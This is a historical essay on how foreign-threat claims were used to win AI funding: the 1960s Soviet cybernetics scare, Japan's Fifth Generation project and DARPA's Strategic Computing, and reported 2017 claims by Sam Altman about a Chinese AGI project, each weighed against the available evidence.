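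Within five days, one analyst's private opinion had become a forecast by Schlesinger, a presidential assistant, and nobody had checked it. Schlesinger had at least dated the danger and described it clearly enough that others could later check whether he was right. He raised the matter with President Kennedy in November, and on the 28th Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare what the two countries were doing.

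### The panel

Wiesner knew the subject well. He had run the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Wiener as his mentor. He called the idea of a "cybernetics gap" "ridiculous in the extreme". The MIT biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired Wiesner's panel, which included computer scientists, a physiologist, the psychologist George Miller and two mathematical economists.

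One of the economists, Kenneth Arrow, had written in a letter of 1 November 1962, before Kennedy asked for the panel, that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the similar work American corporations were doing for themselves. The Soviets were gathering an enormous amount of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well.

It is unclear how the panel's work ended. Baltic Worlds reports that the panel met several times in 1963 and that the study stopped after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Herbert Simon, a leading AI researcher who took part in the panel's work, wrote in his 1991 memoir that the panel had told Wiesner that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Both accounts could be true if the panel gave Wiesner its opinion before it stopped meeting. But Simon was writing almost thirty years later, and his memory may have been influenced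 by knowing that the Soviet Union had not come to dominate the world through cybernetics.

Simon also wrote that if the panel had reported that the Soviet project was dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. The panel's verdict is more believable because it gave up that money, though the only evidence of the panel's honesty is the account of someone who took part.

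In 1964, after leaving the White House, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge". The only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

### Whether any money followed

American AI researchers got their money anyway. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded AI at MIT and elsewhere so generously that MIT's Marvin Minsky recalled having no way to spend it all. The timing and personal ties suggest a connection with the alarm. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office responsible, was close to Wiesner and had worked with Miller and Rosenblith.

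But Licklider had published his plans for networks of interactive computers in 1960, two years before Ford's talk. He remembered arguing to Pentagon officials that American commanders could not control forces with computers that took in a batch of work and returned the answers later. Gerovitch believes the scare drew American science administrators' attention to how people work with computers, but he doesn't identify any grant that resulted from it. He also thinks the scare made it harder to get federal money for anything called cybernetics, because the word now sounded communist.

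George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré writer, was the clearest beneficiary of the alarm. In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript from him. Paloczi-Horvath wanted "a new crash programme" and predicted that the public would soon worry about a "computer-gap" as it had about the missile gap. The United States did not start a crash programme in cybernetics, and Wiesner thought the idea of a gap was absurd, but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research and the publication of a revised version.

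### The CIA's study of Soviet AI

The CIA continued to follow the subject, and in February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, published a survey partly for officials and the military, Levien and Maron's *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (1964). The CIA also prepared a separate study, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which is dated July 1964 in the agency's records and went out that September.

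For this study the CIA (1964) relied chiefly on what Soviet scientists had published by 1 May 1964, which its analysts had read widely and carefully. They described, for example, how Mark Ayzerman, a researcher in Moscow, had taught a computer to recognise handwritten digits without specifying which features to use. He used five digits, each written in 160 ways. With one method, the computer was trained on 40 samples of each digit and correctly identified 83 to 89% of the rest. With another, it needed only 10 samples of each and made no mistakes, although its accuracy fell to 85% when it had to tell all ten digits apart. The analysts noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts used a very similar method.

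Experiments like Ayzerman's were good evidence that Soviet scientists could keep up with Americans in pattern recognition. The analysts went further and concluded that Soviet work in both theory and hardware was "about as advanced" as American work and would probably continue at an equal or faster rate. They thought significant theoretical achievements were "highly probable" within five years.

The analysts expected faster progress because the field had official support. In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists had met in Moscow to debate the philosophy of cybernetics, including whether a machine can think. The analysts inferred that the regime must attach great importance to a subject if it let people disagree about it openly. Perhaps it did, but allowing debate required much less commitment than paying for computers. The study's conclusions have only one sentence about building anything, which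 predicts that Soviet engineers "probably will be able to produce the equipment" once theories have become designs.

The same analysts gave good reasons to doubt their own comparison. In the preface they wrote that researchers had merely scratched the surface of AI, and that its potential could be "only dimly seen and not evaluated at present". They also explained that the field had no agreed standards. An American expert who found no Soviet work on his favourite approach would mark the Soviets down, while his opponents would credit them with avoiding a dead end. Without agreed standards, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the two countries were level, let alone which would move faster.

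Their judgments on particular topics were better supported. They put the Soviets two to three years behind, as of 1961, in self-organising systems, which change their own rules as they gain experience. Neither country had got far in planning. But an official who turned straight to the numbered conclusions would have read that the Soviets were level and perhaps gaining, and would have missed the warning in the preface.

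### The follow-up of 1966

Two years later the CIA circulated a secret survey, *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). One copy went to the president's science adviser and 76 to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The analysts now thought Soviet progress in cybernetics was accelerating, and they had figures showing growth.

The figures were weaker evidence of growth than they seemed. The number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled, but at least two of the new ones, in Yerevan and Baku, were reorganised computer centres. The number of computer centres that might one day join the national network had risen from 240 to 350 in a year. According to a footnote, the additional 110 were "built or identified" in 1965, so some of the increase may have come from the CIA getting better at finding them.

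The survey also contained plenty of evidence for a calmer view. American scientists who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control in September 1965 got the impression that most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage. Where computers were in use, they processed and displayed data for people who still worked the controls by hand. These systems were far from the self-teaching computers that Schlesinger had warned could arrive by 1970.

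The largest Soviet computer that the analysts knew of, the BESM-6, could perform up to a million operations a second. But its input and output equipment was comparable to units that Americans had been able to buy for six years, and ordinary Soviet users would wait some years for machines that benefited from its design. The analysts blamed Soviet weakness in computers on poor production technology rather than a lack of scientific knowledge, although in 1964 they had assumed that production problems would probably resolve themselves.

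The analysts had also become less impressed by Soviet AI. They called the Soviets latecomers to heuristic programming, in which a computer solves problems by rules of thumb, and said that Soviet methods drew on American work. Researchers at a conference in Rostov had failed to explain how to create "an artificial intellect", although the analysts acknowledged that they were "at least talking about the problem". The national network, perhaps the programme's highest priority, was also at an early stage.

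### What happened to the network

The CIA suggested in a February 1964 report that a site in Moscow had been chosen for the network's headquarters and that architects and engineers were already drawing up plans. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the Soviet government had founded in 1963, was responsible for developing the system. According to Baltic Worlds, the institute's staff were crammed into a few rooms and had no computer.

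| What Americans expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A headquarters in Moscow, with the site chosen by 1964 | The institute got its own building in the mid-1970s |
| Regional groups of computer centres linked by 1967 | In 1967 the institute got its first computer, a slow one, and put it in a local high school |
| Hundreds of centres that might become nodes | Most had one machine at most and no link to any other; the institute's first network joined two computers |
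| Whole industries under closed-loop control by 1970 | Ministries introduced separate systems in the 1970s and kept their old ways of managing |

Besides the shortage of machines, the network faced resistance from many officials, because a computer that made economic decisions would take those decisions away from them. They rarely refused outright. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes how many party and government agencies debated and revised the proposals through the 1960s and 1970s. In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own network, to share it with civilians. The ministry replied that it got as much money as it asked for and the economists got nothing, so if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

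When the government put computers into economic management in the 1970s, each ministry built its own system, and the systems could not exchange data. The ministries regarded information as power and kept it to themselves. The computers added to the paperwork they were meant to reduce. According to Nautilus, the number of documents rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion a year in the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

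According to Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Soviet scientists and officials kept trying to build a national network until 1989 and never succeeded. ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, went online in 1969. It came out of Licklider's old office at ARPA, and its first purpose was to let research groups share computers.

### How the analysts went wrong

CIA analysts mistook the hopes of Soviet scientists for Soviet government policy. Much of what the analysts read was closer to lobbying by scientists who promised that computers would perfect the planned economy and were trying to persuade their own unconvinced officials. The scientists would have written the same articles whether the government was already building the network or they were still asking for it.

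The second mistake was to treat published theory as a sign that the Soviets could build what they described. A mathematician can publish a method for recognising digits without using a computer, but a state that wants to run its economy by computer needs thousands of machines, reliable lines between them, and factory managers who report honest figures. The analysts would have learned more from a count of computers delivered to civilian institutes than from another hundred articles.

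In their defence, such a count was hard to get, and they had reason to distrust signs of Soviet weakness. The military had concealed a serious computer programme behind the press campaign of the early 1950s, and might have been hiding another. But the network in Kitov's plan was meant to serve factories and ministries across the country, so Wiesner could look for it on a visit in 1964, and the scientists on the steamship could ask about it in 1965.

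No company was behind the alarm, and none of the people raising it was selling computers. Ford's branch existed to study Soviet cybernetics, so it had some interest in the subject being important. An Air Force colonel in charge of foreign technology later warned that Moscow might impose a computerised system of control on the United States. Ford complained that his country lacked a programme and a philosophy, and Kennedy could respond by asking some professors to look into it. They included AI researchers, who would have been among the first to receive funding if they had agreed with Ford.

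## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the money it released in the West, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, learn and understand ordinary language. MITI launched the project in 1982 and called it the Fifth Generation because the new machines were to follow four generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips. CIA analysts had pieced together their picture of the Soviet computer network of the 1960s from journals and conference papers, but foreign delegations could attend the Fifth Generation conference, and American magazines printed the project's technical targets. Western observers agreed that the project existed but argued about what it would achieve.

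### What Japan set out to build

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited the Fifth Generation project and described it in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, ran it from a new institute called ICOT. He had borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japan's leading computer companies for three years at a time. The project was therefore a tiny part of Japan's work on computers, though the plan called for more staff later. In a January 1984 magazine report, *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, Clifford put the cost at $450 million.

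Fuchi's engineers based their design on logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer must carry out. In logic programming, the user instead supplies facts, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carla's father", and rules, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". The computer can then infer that Anna is Carla's grandmother. The engineers chose Prolog, a European logic programming language, and planned to run it on machines with many processors working in parallel.

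The American government had a good summary of Japan's targets in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo to the main intelligence agencies with charts that drew on magazines such as *Byte* and *Computerworld*. The Japanese wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. Each inference took 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even the low end of the target meant at least 10 billion instructions a second. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American response, conventional machines of the time ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

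Some of the planned uses had equally clear targets. A translation system was to know 100,000 words and get 90% of its output right, with people fixing the rest. It was to cost no more than 30% as much as human translators. Other goals were vague. The machines were supposed to "learn, associate, and infer", but the charts included no test for whether they had.

MITI was also paying for a $200 million project to build very fast computers for scientific calculation. The charts list the two projects separately, but the memo's text combines them in a question about whether Washington should help to develop "the fifth generation supercomputer". The mistake mattered because an official could take progress in fast arithmetic, which was a known engineering problem, as a sign of progress in machine reasoning, which was not.

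### The warning to Congress

The best-known warning came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing an illness. The book predicted that this kind of "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s, and warned that America was in deep trouble unless it organised an effort to compete.

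Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well and had many contacts in it. He also had something to gain, because the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA until 1972), had long funded his work. When he testified to the House science committee, he recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could answer Japan, and compared it to MITI. He also said, "The era of reasoning machines is inevitable." According to Roland and Shiman, other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously.

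Congress had already watched Japan overtake American companies in other industries. By 1982 only three American companies were making the latest memory chips in volume. They lost a combined $46.5 million on them that year, and their trade association blamed Japanese competition for the losses. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He mentioned cars and microchips and said computers would be next. DARPA was asking for $50 million to start a programme, and Battista told it to spend substantially more.

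Japan's record with cars and chips was evidence that its companies were good at improving existing products, but nobody had yet built a machine with common sense for them to copy and make more cheaply.

In January 1983 the White House science office convened a committee on supercomputers, whose members disagreed too much to reach a consensus. The Intelligence Community Staff sent the committee's questions to the CIA and two other agencies in a memo, asking how likely Japan was to succeed, what the basis for that opinion was, and how Japan's success would affect each agency's work. The memo's author saw no strong commitment in the government to any response. The CIA assessed Japan's prospects in February and promised a longer study, but its answer is not public because it withheld 26 pages when it released the file in 2010.

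### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason* and divided the Japanese project into two parts. The first was to build parallel machines for logic programming, which he called straightforward engineering and had little doubt would succeed. The second was to make the machines intelligent, which required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy himself worked on giving computers common sense, and on his visit he asked who was working on that problem. He was told "no-one". He thought the problem probably didn't suit engineers on loan for three years.

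McCarthy also disliked the talk of a race. Western writers were describing "a battle to the death" that only one country's computer industry could survive. He pointed out that journalists had recently tired of the energy crisis, and that editors seemed to want stories about AI roughly every seven years. He added that some computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments.

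McCarthy had reasons to be biased. He had created LISP, the language most American AI researchers used, and the Japanese had chosen Prolog instead. He also wanted governments to fund unsolicited proposals, which would have suited researchers like him. But he gave reasons that others could check, and he predicted which half of the project would work.

He agreed with Feigenbaum and McCorduck on one point, that America should not copy the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's managers had known from the start what they needed to build, so they could cut everything else. In AI nobody knew which research would matter. He warned that if the government imposed a single plan, "the group with the best political skills might get their ideas adopted".

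### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

DARPA's plan for a large AI programme started independently of Japan's project. In the autumn of 1981 Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, was already asking for more money. He believed that recent advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined, and that the lean budgets of the 1970s had left university researchers with more ideas than they could fund. His director, Robert Cooper, agreed, but Congress had twice refused to increase DARPA's budget for basic research.

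Ten years later, Cooper explained his solution to the historian Arthur Norberg in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993). He would create a big, visible programme aimed at military problems and quietly use part of the money for basic research. If the programme came to $100 million, he could "rake off 30 or 40 million". University researchers disliked the idea of working to specific goals. Cooper told them that with so much money going to the military projects, "no one will understand what we're doing", and they accepted.

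Kahn and Cooper visited ICOT and the large computer companies in Japan and came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong path. They still used the Japanese threat to justify the big programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan to collect material for it. This is a rare case of a speaker admitting to threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports.

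The sales pitch was that the programme would strengthen computer research, keep America ahead of Japan and give the armed forces useful machines. The version for computer scientists put research first, Japan second and military products last. The version for the Pentagon started with the products, because a general with no interest in chip design might still want a robot scout that could cross a minefield. The Japanese threat did the most to sell the programme in Congress, although Kahn and Cooper believed in that part least.

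The written proposals changed in a similar way.

| Version | Rival or reason | Sum proposed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan, which was said to be planning five times America's spending on AI | $648 to $730 million over six years |
| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | $689 million for the first of two phases |
| October 1983 | "Critical problems in defense"; the summary names no rival | About $600 million over five years |

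In the first version, Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Eight months later he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival, but he still wanted to fund research in microchips, computer design and AI. This suggests that the threat had not shaped the programme, since a change of rival should then have changed the research too.

Lynn Conway, a computer scientist DARPA had recruited from Xerox, led the rewriting of the final version while Kahn was in hospital in 1983. Cooper wanted something he could sell to Congress, and Conway gave him a livelier document built around military uses. In Kahn's drafts, better chips would lead to better computers, then to better AI, and eventually to applications that nobody could yet specify. Conway started with the applications, which would "pull" the research along.

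The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), argues that existing computers could not adapt when an enemy did something unexpected. It gives the example of an aircraft-tracking radar in a recent conflict. Four planes approached together and then split up in different directions, and the radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. Programmers needed several days to write and deliver a fix. This military problem would have been just as serious if Japan had never announced its project.

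DARPA asked for $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the law that approved the programme.

A year into the programme, an advisory panel to the Pentagon reported on military uses of the new computers. The panel as a whole endorsed the programme, but two engineers doubted that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important machines, and Robert Everett, who had helped to build America's air defence system. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. He recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which commercial manufacturers were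 already improving.

### What the billion dollars bought

By the time Strategic Computing ended in June 1993, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it, more than its computing office had spent in its first two decades. The programme did not produce the general machine intelligence the plan had promised. Its three original military applications had mixed results, according to Roland and Shiman.

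| Application | What DARPA promised | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | A scout that could plan its own route and cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | A test vehicle that averaged 14 km/h in its 1987 demonstration; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | A computer that could help a fighter pilot with everything from navigation to tactics | Some useful components, before DARPA cancelled it |
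| Naval battle management | A system that could infer what the enemy was doing, propose strikes, simulate them and explain its reasoning | Two expert systems that the navy used for planning and analysis |

The land vehicle was the programme's showpiece. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-ton machine and ran it on a test track near Denver. A video camera filmed the road, and software found the edges, calculated the centre line and steered along it. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before.

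But the vehicle had trouble with small changes, such as shadows, patches in the asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road. In autumn, it also had trouble when the lower sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface. The engineers had hoped for one program that could follow any road, but they needed different programs for flat ground, hills and curves.

DARPA could not let its showpiece, a self-driving vehicle, fail in public demonstrations before Congress and the press, so Martin Marietta chose cautious methods that would pass the next test. University researchers were supposed to try out new ideas on the vehicle, but it was usually in use for rehearsals. In the summer of 1987 it drove across country on a route it had planned itself. A review panel visited the site that November, a day after a successful demonstration, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University,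 complained that the project was too driven by demonstrations. DARPA soon dropped the remaining milestones. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and one officer said it would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and white.

Cooper had wanted applications like this one because he needed something concrete to win funding. That affected how DARPA spent the money, and in this case it held the research back. Carnegie Mellon, which had its own vehicle and fewer demonstrations to prepare, continued its research. By the mid-1990s one of its later vehicles had reached 62 miles per hour on a highway using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had largely ignored.

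Other parts of the programme did better. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the plan's goals. DARPA also supported computers with many processors working in parallel, which proved useful for some scientific work but were very hard to program. In the 1991 Gulf War the military used the DART program to plan the movement of supplies. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that DART alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. The claim is hard to check because it depends on how well the planners would have managed without DART.

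Cooper saw training more researchers as one of the programme's main aims. He told Norberg that he still met people every day who had studied with the programme's money and now worked in the field. His favourite example was a Stanford graduate whose company sold expert systems for running spacecraft and power stations. Cooper sat on the company's board, so he was not a neutral witness, but funding more graduate students does tend to produce more experts.

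### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies used the Japanese threat to argue for a change in the law. In early 1982, William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought industry leaders together in Florida and proposed that they pool their research. This led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which set up in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. Norris said that companies needed to cooperate mainly because of "the Japanese threat", and his slogan was "It's time to play hardball with Japan." He had also proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, without success.

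MCC had 13 members by January 1984 and 21 by 1985. It expected to spend $50 to $100 million a year, but its members invested about $300 million over eight years, according to Roland and Shiman. It worked on software, computer design, chip packaging and computer-aided design, much the same areas that Japan had chosen.

Companies that cooperated on research risked antitrust lawsuits, in which they could be made to pay three times the damage they had caused. In 1984 Congress limited this to the actual damage for joint research. More than 173 groups of companies had registered under the new rules by 1991. The change needed no large appropriation and stayed in force after the alarm that had helped to bring it about faded.

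Japan may not have been the only rival MCC's members had in mind. An aide to Senator Gary Hart told Clifford that IBM's move into new markets and the deregulation of telecommunications, which freed AT&T to compete, might also have stirred interest. IBM alone earned nearly as much from electronics as all 13 members combined. Neither IBM nor AT&T joined MCC. Smaller firms that feared IBM had good reason to want shared research, but they would have got less sympathy in Congress by talking about IBM than by talking about Japan.

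In Europe, the threat persuaded governments to change how they paid for research. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven explains in his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that officials left the Japanese conference believing that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers. Britain set up the Alvey programme, with about £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. The European Community set up ESPRIT, which spent about 1.5 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) in its first phase, roughly half of it paid by the participating companies.

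Before then, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, even within one country. Under the new programmes they worked together on research that no single company would sell directly. Treleaven found that his own university, University College London, ended up working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. He credits Japan with changing how Europeans organised research, though he was writing an evaluation for the Japanese project and so had a reason to be generous about its influence.

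### The end of the project, and two ways to read it

In June 1992 the Japanese government announced that it would give the project's software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners. According to the *New York Times* report from Tokyo, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and produced little that its own computer industry wanted. The choice of technology had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction. Fuchi recalled that people had once criticised him for being too reckless, and said they now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The project did train hundreds of engineers, and perhaps thousands.

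McCarthy had been right that common sense would be the difficult part, and nobody in Japan or elsewhere managed to give it to machines on schedule. DARPA spent more than twice as much as Japan and also failed to build a thinking machine. Roland and Shiman judge that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those years, but they credit many companies and programmes, and the Japanese may have been on the wrong path from the start.

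As a forecast, the warning was a false alarm, but it was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The Japanese government was directing the project and did want machines that could reason, and Japanese companies had recently beaten American ones in memory chips. A member of Congress in 1983 could not easily have known that the project would fail. Kahn and Cooper had much better information because they had looked into it in Japan. They could have told Congress that the project was behind and still argued for the funding on its merits.

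The Japanese project was arguably a useful pretext, because Congress had refused when advocates asked openly for more research money. The larger budget then paid for better speech recognition, a generation of graduate students and some practical military software. But a billion dollars of computer research was likely to produce something useful whatever the justification. It is also unclear how much of the money was due to Japan. Reagan was already increasing military spending rapidly, mainly because of the Soviet Union, and Kahn had made his proposal independently of the Japanese announcement. A less dramatic argument might have won DARPA a smaller programme, with fewer demonstrations to rehearse for and more time for the research Kahn wanted.

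The pretext also made it harder for Congress to judge what it was funding. Members who voted for the programme in 1983 thought they were paying for a response to Japan and for military machines. The official who recommended it doubted the Japanese threat and was counting on members not to notice that they were also paying for basic research Congress had declined to fund.

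## OpenAI's 2017 claim of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project

Robert Cooper admitted to historians that he had used the Japanese threat to sell DARPA's AI programme. In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, reportedly made a similar argument about China to American intelligence officials. Altman has made no such admission. The public knows about his meetings from an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the *New Yorker* published in April 2026.

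In the summer of 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with about 55 staff. According to the magazine's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman told the officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that the government should give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings, and after one of them he told an intelligence official that he would send evidence, but he never did.

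One official looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. The official told the magazine that "it was just being used as a sales pitch" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*).

Altman told the magazine that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way". That could be true even if he had warned the officials about China in other words and asked them for billions. A few days after the article appeared, and just after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, he published a long statement in which he called the article "incendiary" and apologised to people he had hurt. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* does not mention any comment about China in the statement.

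### How good the evidence is

The account of the meetings is based on what unnamed officials remembered nine years later. The magazine cites no notes or minutes for it, and readers cannot judge whether the officials had their own reasons to talk.

The accuracy of Altman's claim depends on his exact words, which are what people forget first. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Altman was right if he told the officials that China had begun a big national push in AI, but nobody has found the AGI Manhattan Project he may instead have described. An official could have confused the two claims in memory over nine years, particularly after the comparison with the Manhattan Project became common.

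The inquiry suggests that Altman did make the stronger claim, because no official would have needed to investigate whether China had an AI plan, or press him for evidence of one, after the *New York Times* had reported it. But it is not known how hard the official looked, or whether anyone searched for unusual purchases of chips, so the failure to find a project is weaker evidence against one than it would be if the method were public.

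Farrow and Marantz were careful reporters. In an interview for WNYC Studios, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. Rivals also brought them damaging allegations about his private life, which they investigated for months and rejected for lack of evidence. Their rejection of these allegations is a reason to trust what they kept, but the allegations are also a sign of how many people wanted to harm him.

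Many outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising one article, so they add no evidence. Some made the story stronger. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that the official had concluded that Altman "had made it all up". The official's quoted words are about what Altman used the claim for, and he could have used a true claim for the same purpose.

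### What OpenAI needed that summer

OpenAI needed money. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published with old emails, the company realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth of compute to build AGI. It had been training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the game was simplified to one player on each side.

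On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Elon Musk, then its co-chair and largest donor, that the laboratory needed more hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, so hardware speed limits what they can discover. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used for this work, and Sutskever estimated that one Google laboratory had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 to $6 million to run for a year. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware.

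Nine days later Musk forwarded the *New York Times* article about China's plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed three steps. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and add a business making AI and hardware from 2018. He listed the third step as "Government project (when: ??)".

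This exchange is the best contemporary evidence that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about government money that summer, though Altman was not on it and the emails contain no mention of a meeting with intelligence officials. The leaders had started to redesign the organisation before they read about China. Brockman and Musk had discussed on 13 July whether a nonprofit was still the right structure, and Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks in his 20 July update. The Chinese plan gave them another argument for something they already wanted, much as the Fifth Generation project had done for Robert Kahn at DARPA.

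Musk's worry also differed from what Altman reportedly described. He thought China would try to take OpenAI's work, which makes most sense if China was behind. Sutskever's comparison of computing power covers Google, its London laboratory DeepMind, and Facebook, but no Chinese laboratory. Brockman's January 2018 list of the field's main achievements of the previous five years includes none from a Chinese laboratory. A secret Chinese programme would not have appeared on such a list, but if Altman had heard of one that justified billions in public spending, his colleagues would probably have mentioned it. OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself in a lawsuit by Musk and blacked out parts of them, so any mention could have been left out or redacted.

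The urgency of the request is harder to explain than its size. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes that Brockman made on 6 November 2017. He put the laboratory's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", so OpenAI could not have used billions at once to catch up with a rival. But the founders expected to need $10 billion eventually, and Altman may have been asking for money to spend over many years.

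### Testing the claim against what was public

China's published plan supports some of the statements inside the claim and weakens others.

| Statement | What the public evidence showed in 2017 |
|---|---|
| China has an AI effort | True, and the government advertised it |
| The state directs it | Partly supported: the state had set national goals, which is less than controlling what researchers do |
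| It aims at AGI | Not shown: the plan's stated uses ranged from farming and manufacturing to security and surveillance |
| It is secret | The plan was public, and Altman offered nothing on a hidden programme |
| It is close, or ahead | The plan was to match American research by 2020, so its authors thought they were behind |
| The United States should pay OpenAI billions | This needed a separate argument, including why OpenAI and not Google, which had far more chips |

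Altman could have made a respectable case from the first two rows by telling the officials that a rival state had announced a serious ambition, and that OpenAI believed AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware, which a state could easily afford. The officials could then have examined OpenAI's cost estimate, the one thing it knew more about than they did. Instead, he relied on rumours to claim that the Chinese project already existed, which the officials could investigate with spies and satellites.

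Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" before. In May 2015, when he first proposed to Musk the laboratory that became OpenAI, he asked in an email whether they should "start a Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He named Google as the rival, writing that if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it would be good for someone else to do it first. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman makes the comparison throughout his arguments, with China as the opponent when he talks about national security and Google when he talks about business. Kahn had also changed the rival between drafts.

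### Invention, exaggeration or hearsay

Altman could have come to make a false claim in several ways, some worse than others. He may have invented it. He may have known about the Chinese plan, or heard gossip about a large laboratory, and made it sound like a secret crash programme. Or someone may have told him that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he believed it and passed it on.

Altman may also have inferred the project's existence himself. His colleagues thought AGI was affordable and perhaps only years away. In the same July email, Sutskever wrote that within as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after one night's experiment, given the right algorithm. Someone who believed that and read that China wanted to lead the world in AI could easily conclude that Beijing must have started. Arthur Compton had reasoned like this in 1942, when he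 assumed German physicists knew what he knew. If Altman did the same, his mistake was honest, but "I've heard things" presents his inference as information from somebody else.

That answer and Altman's failure to send any evidence fit all of these explanations. He would have had no evidence if he had invented the claim, but he might also have had none if he was repeating a rumour, or he might have wanted to protect whoever told him. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whom he had talked to about China before the first meeting, and nobody has published that.

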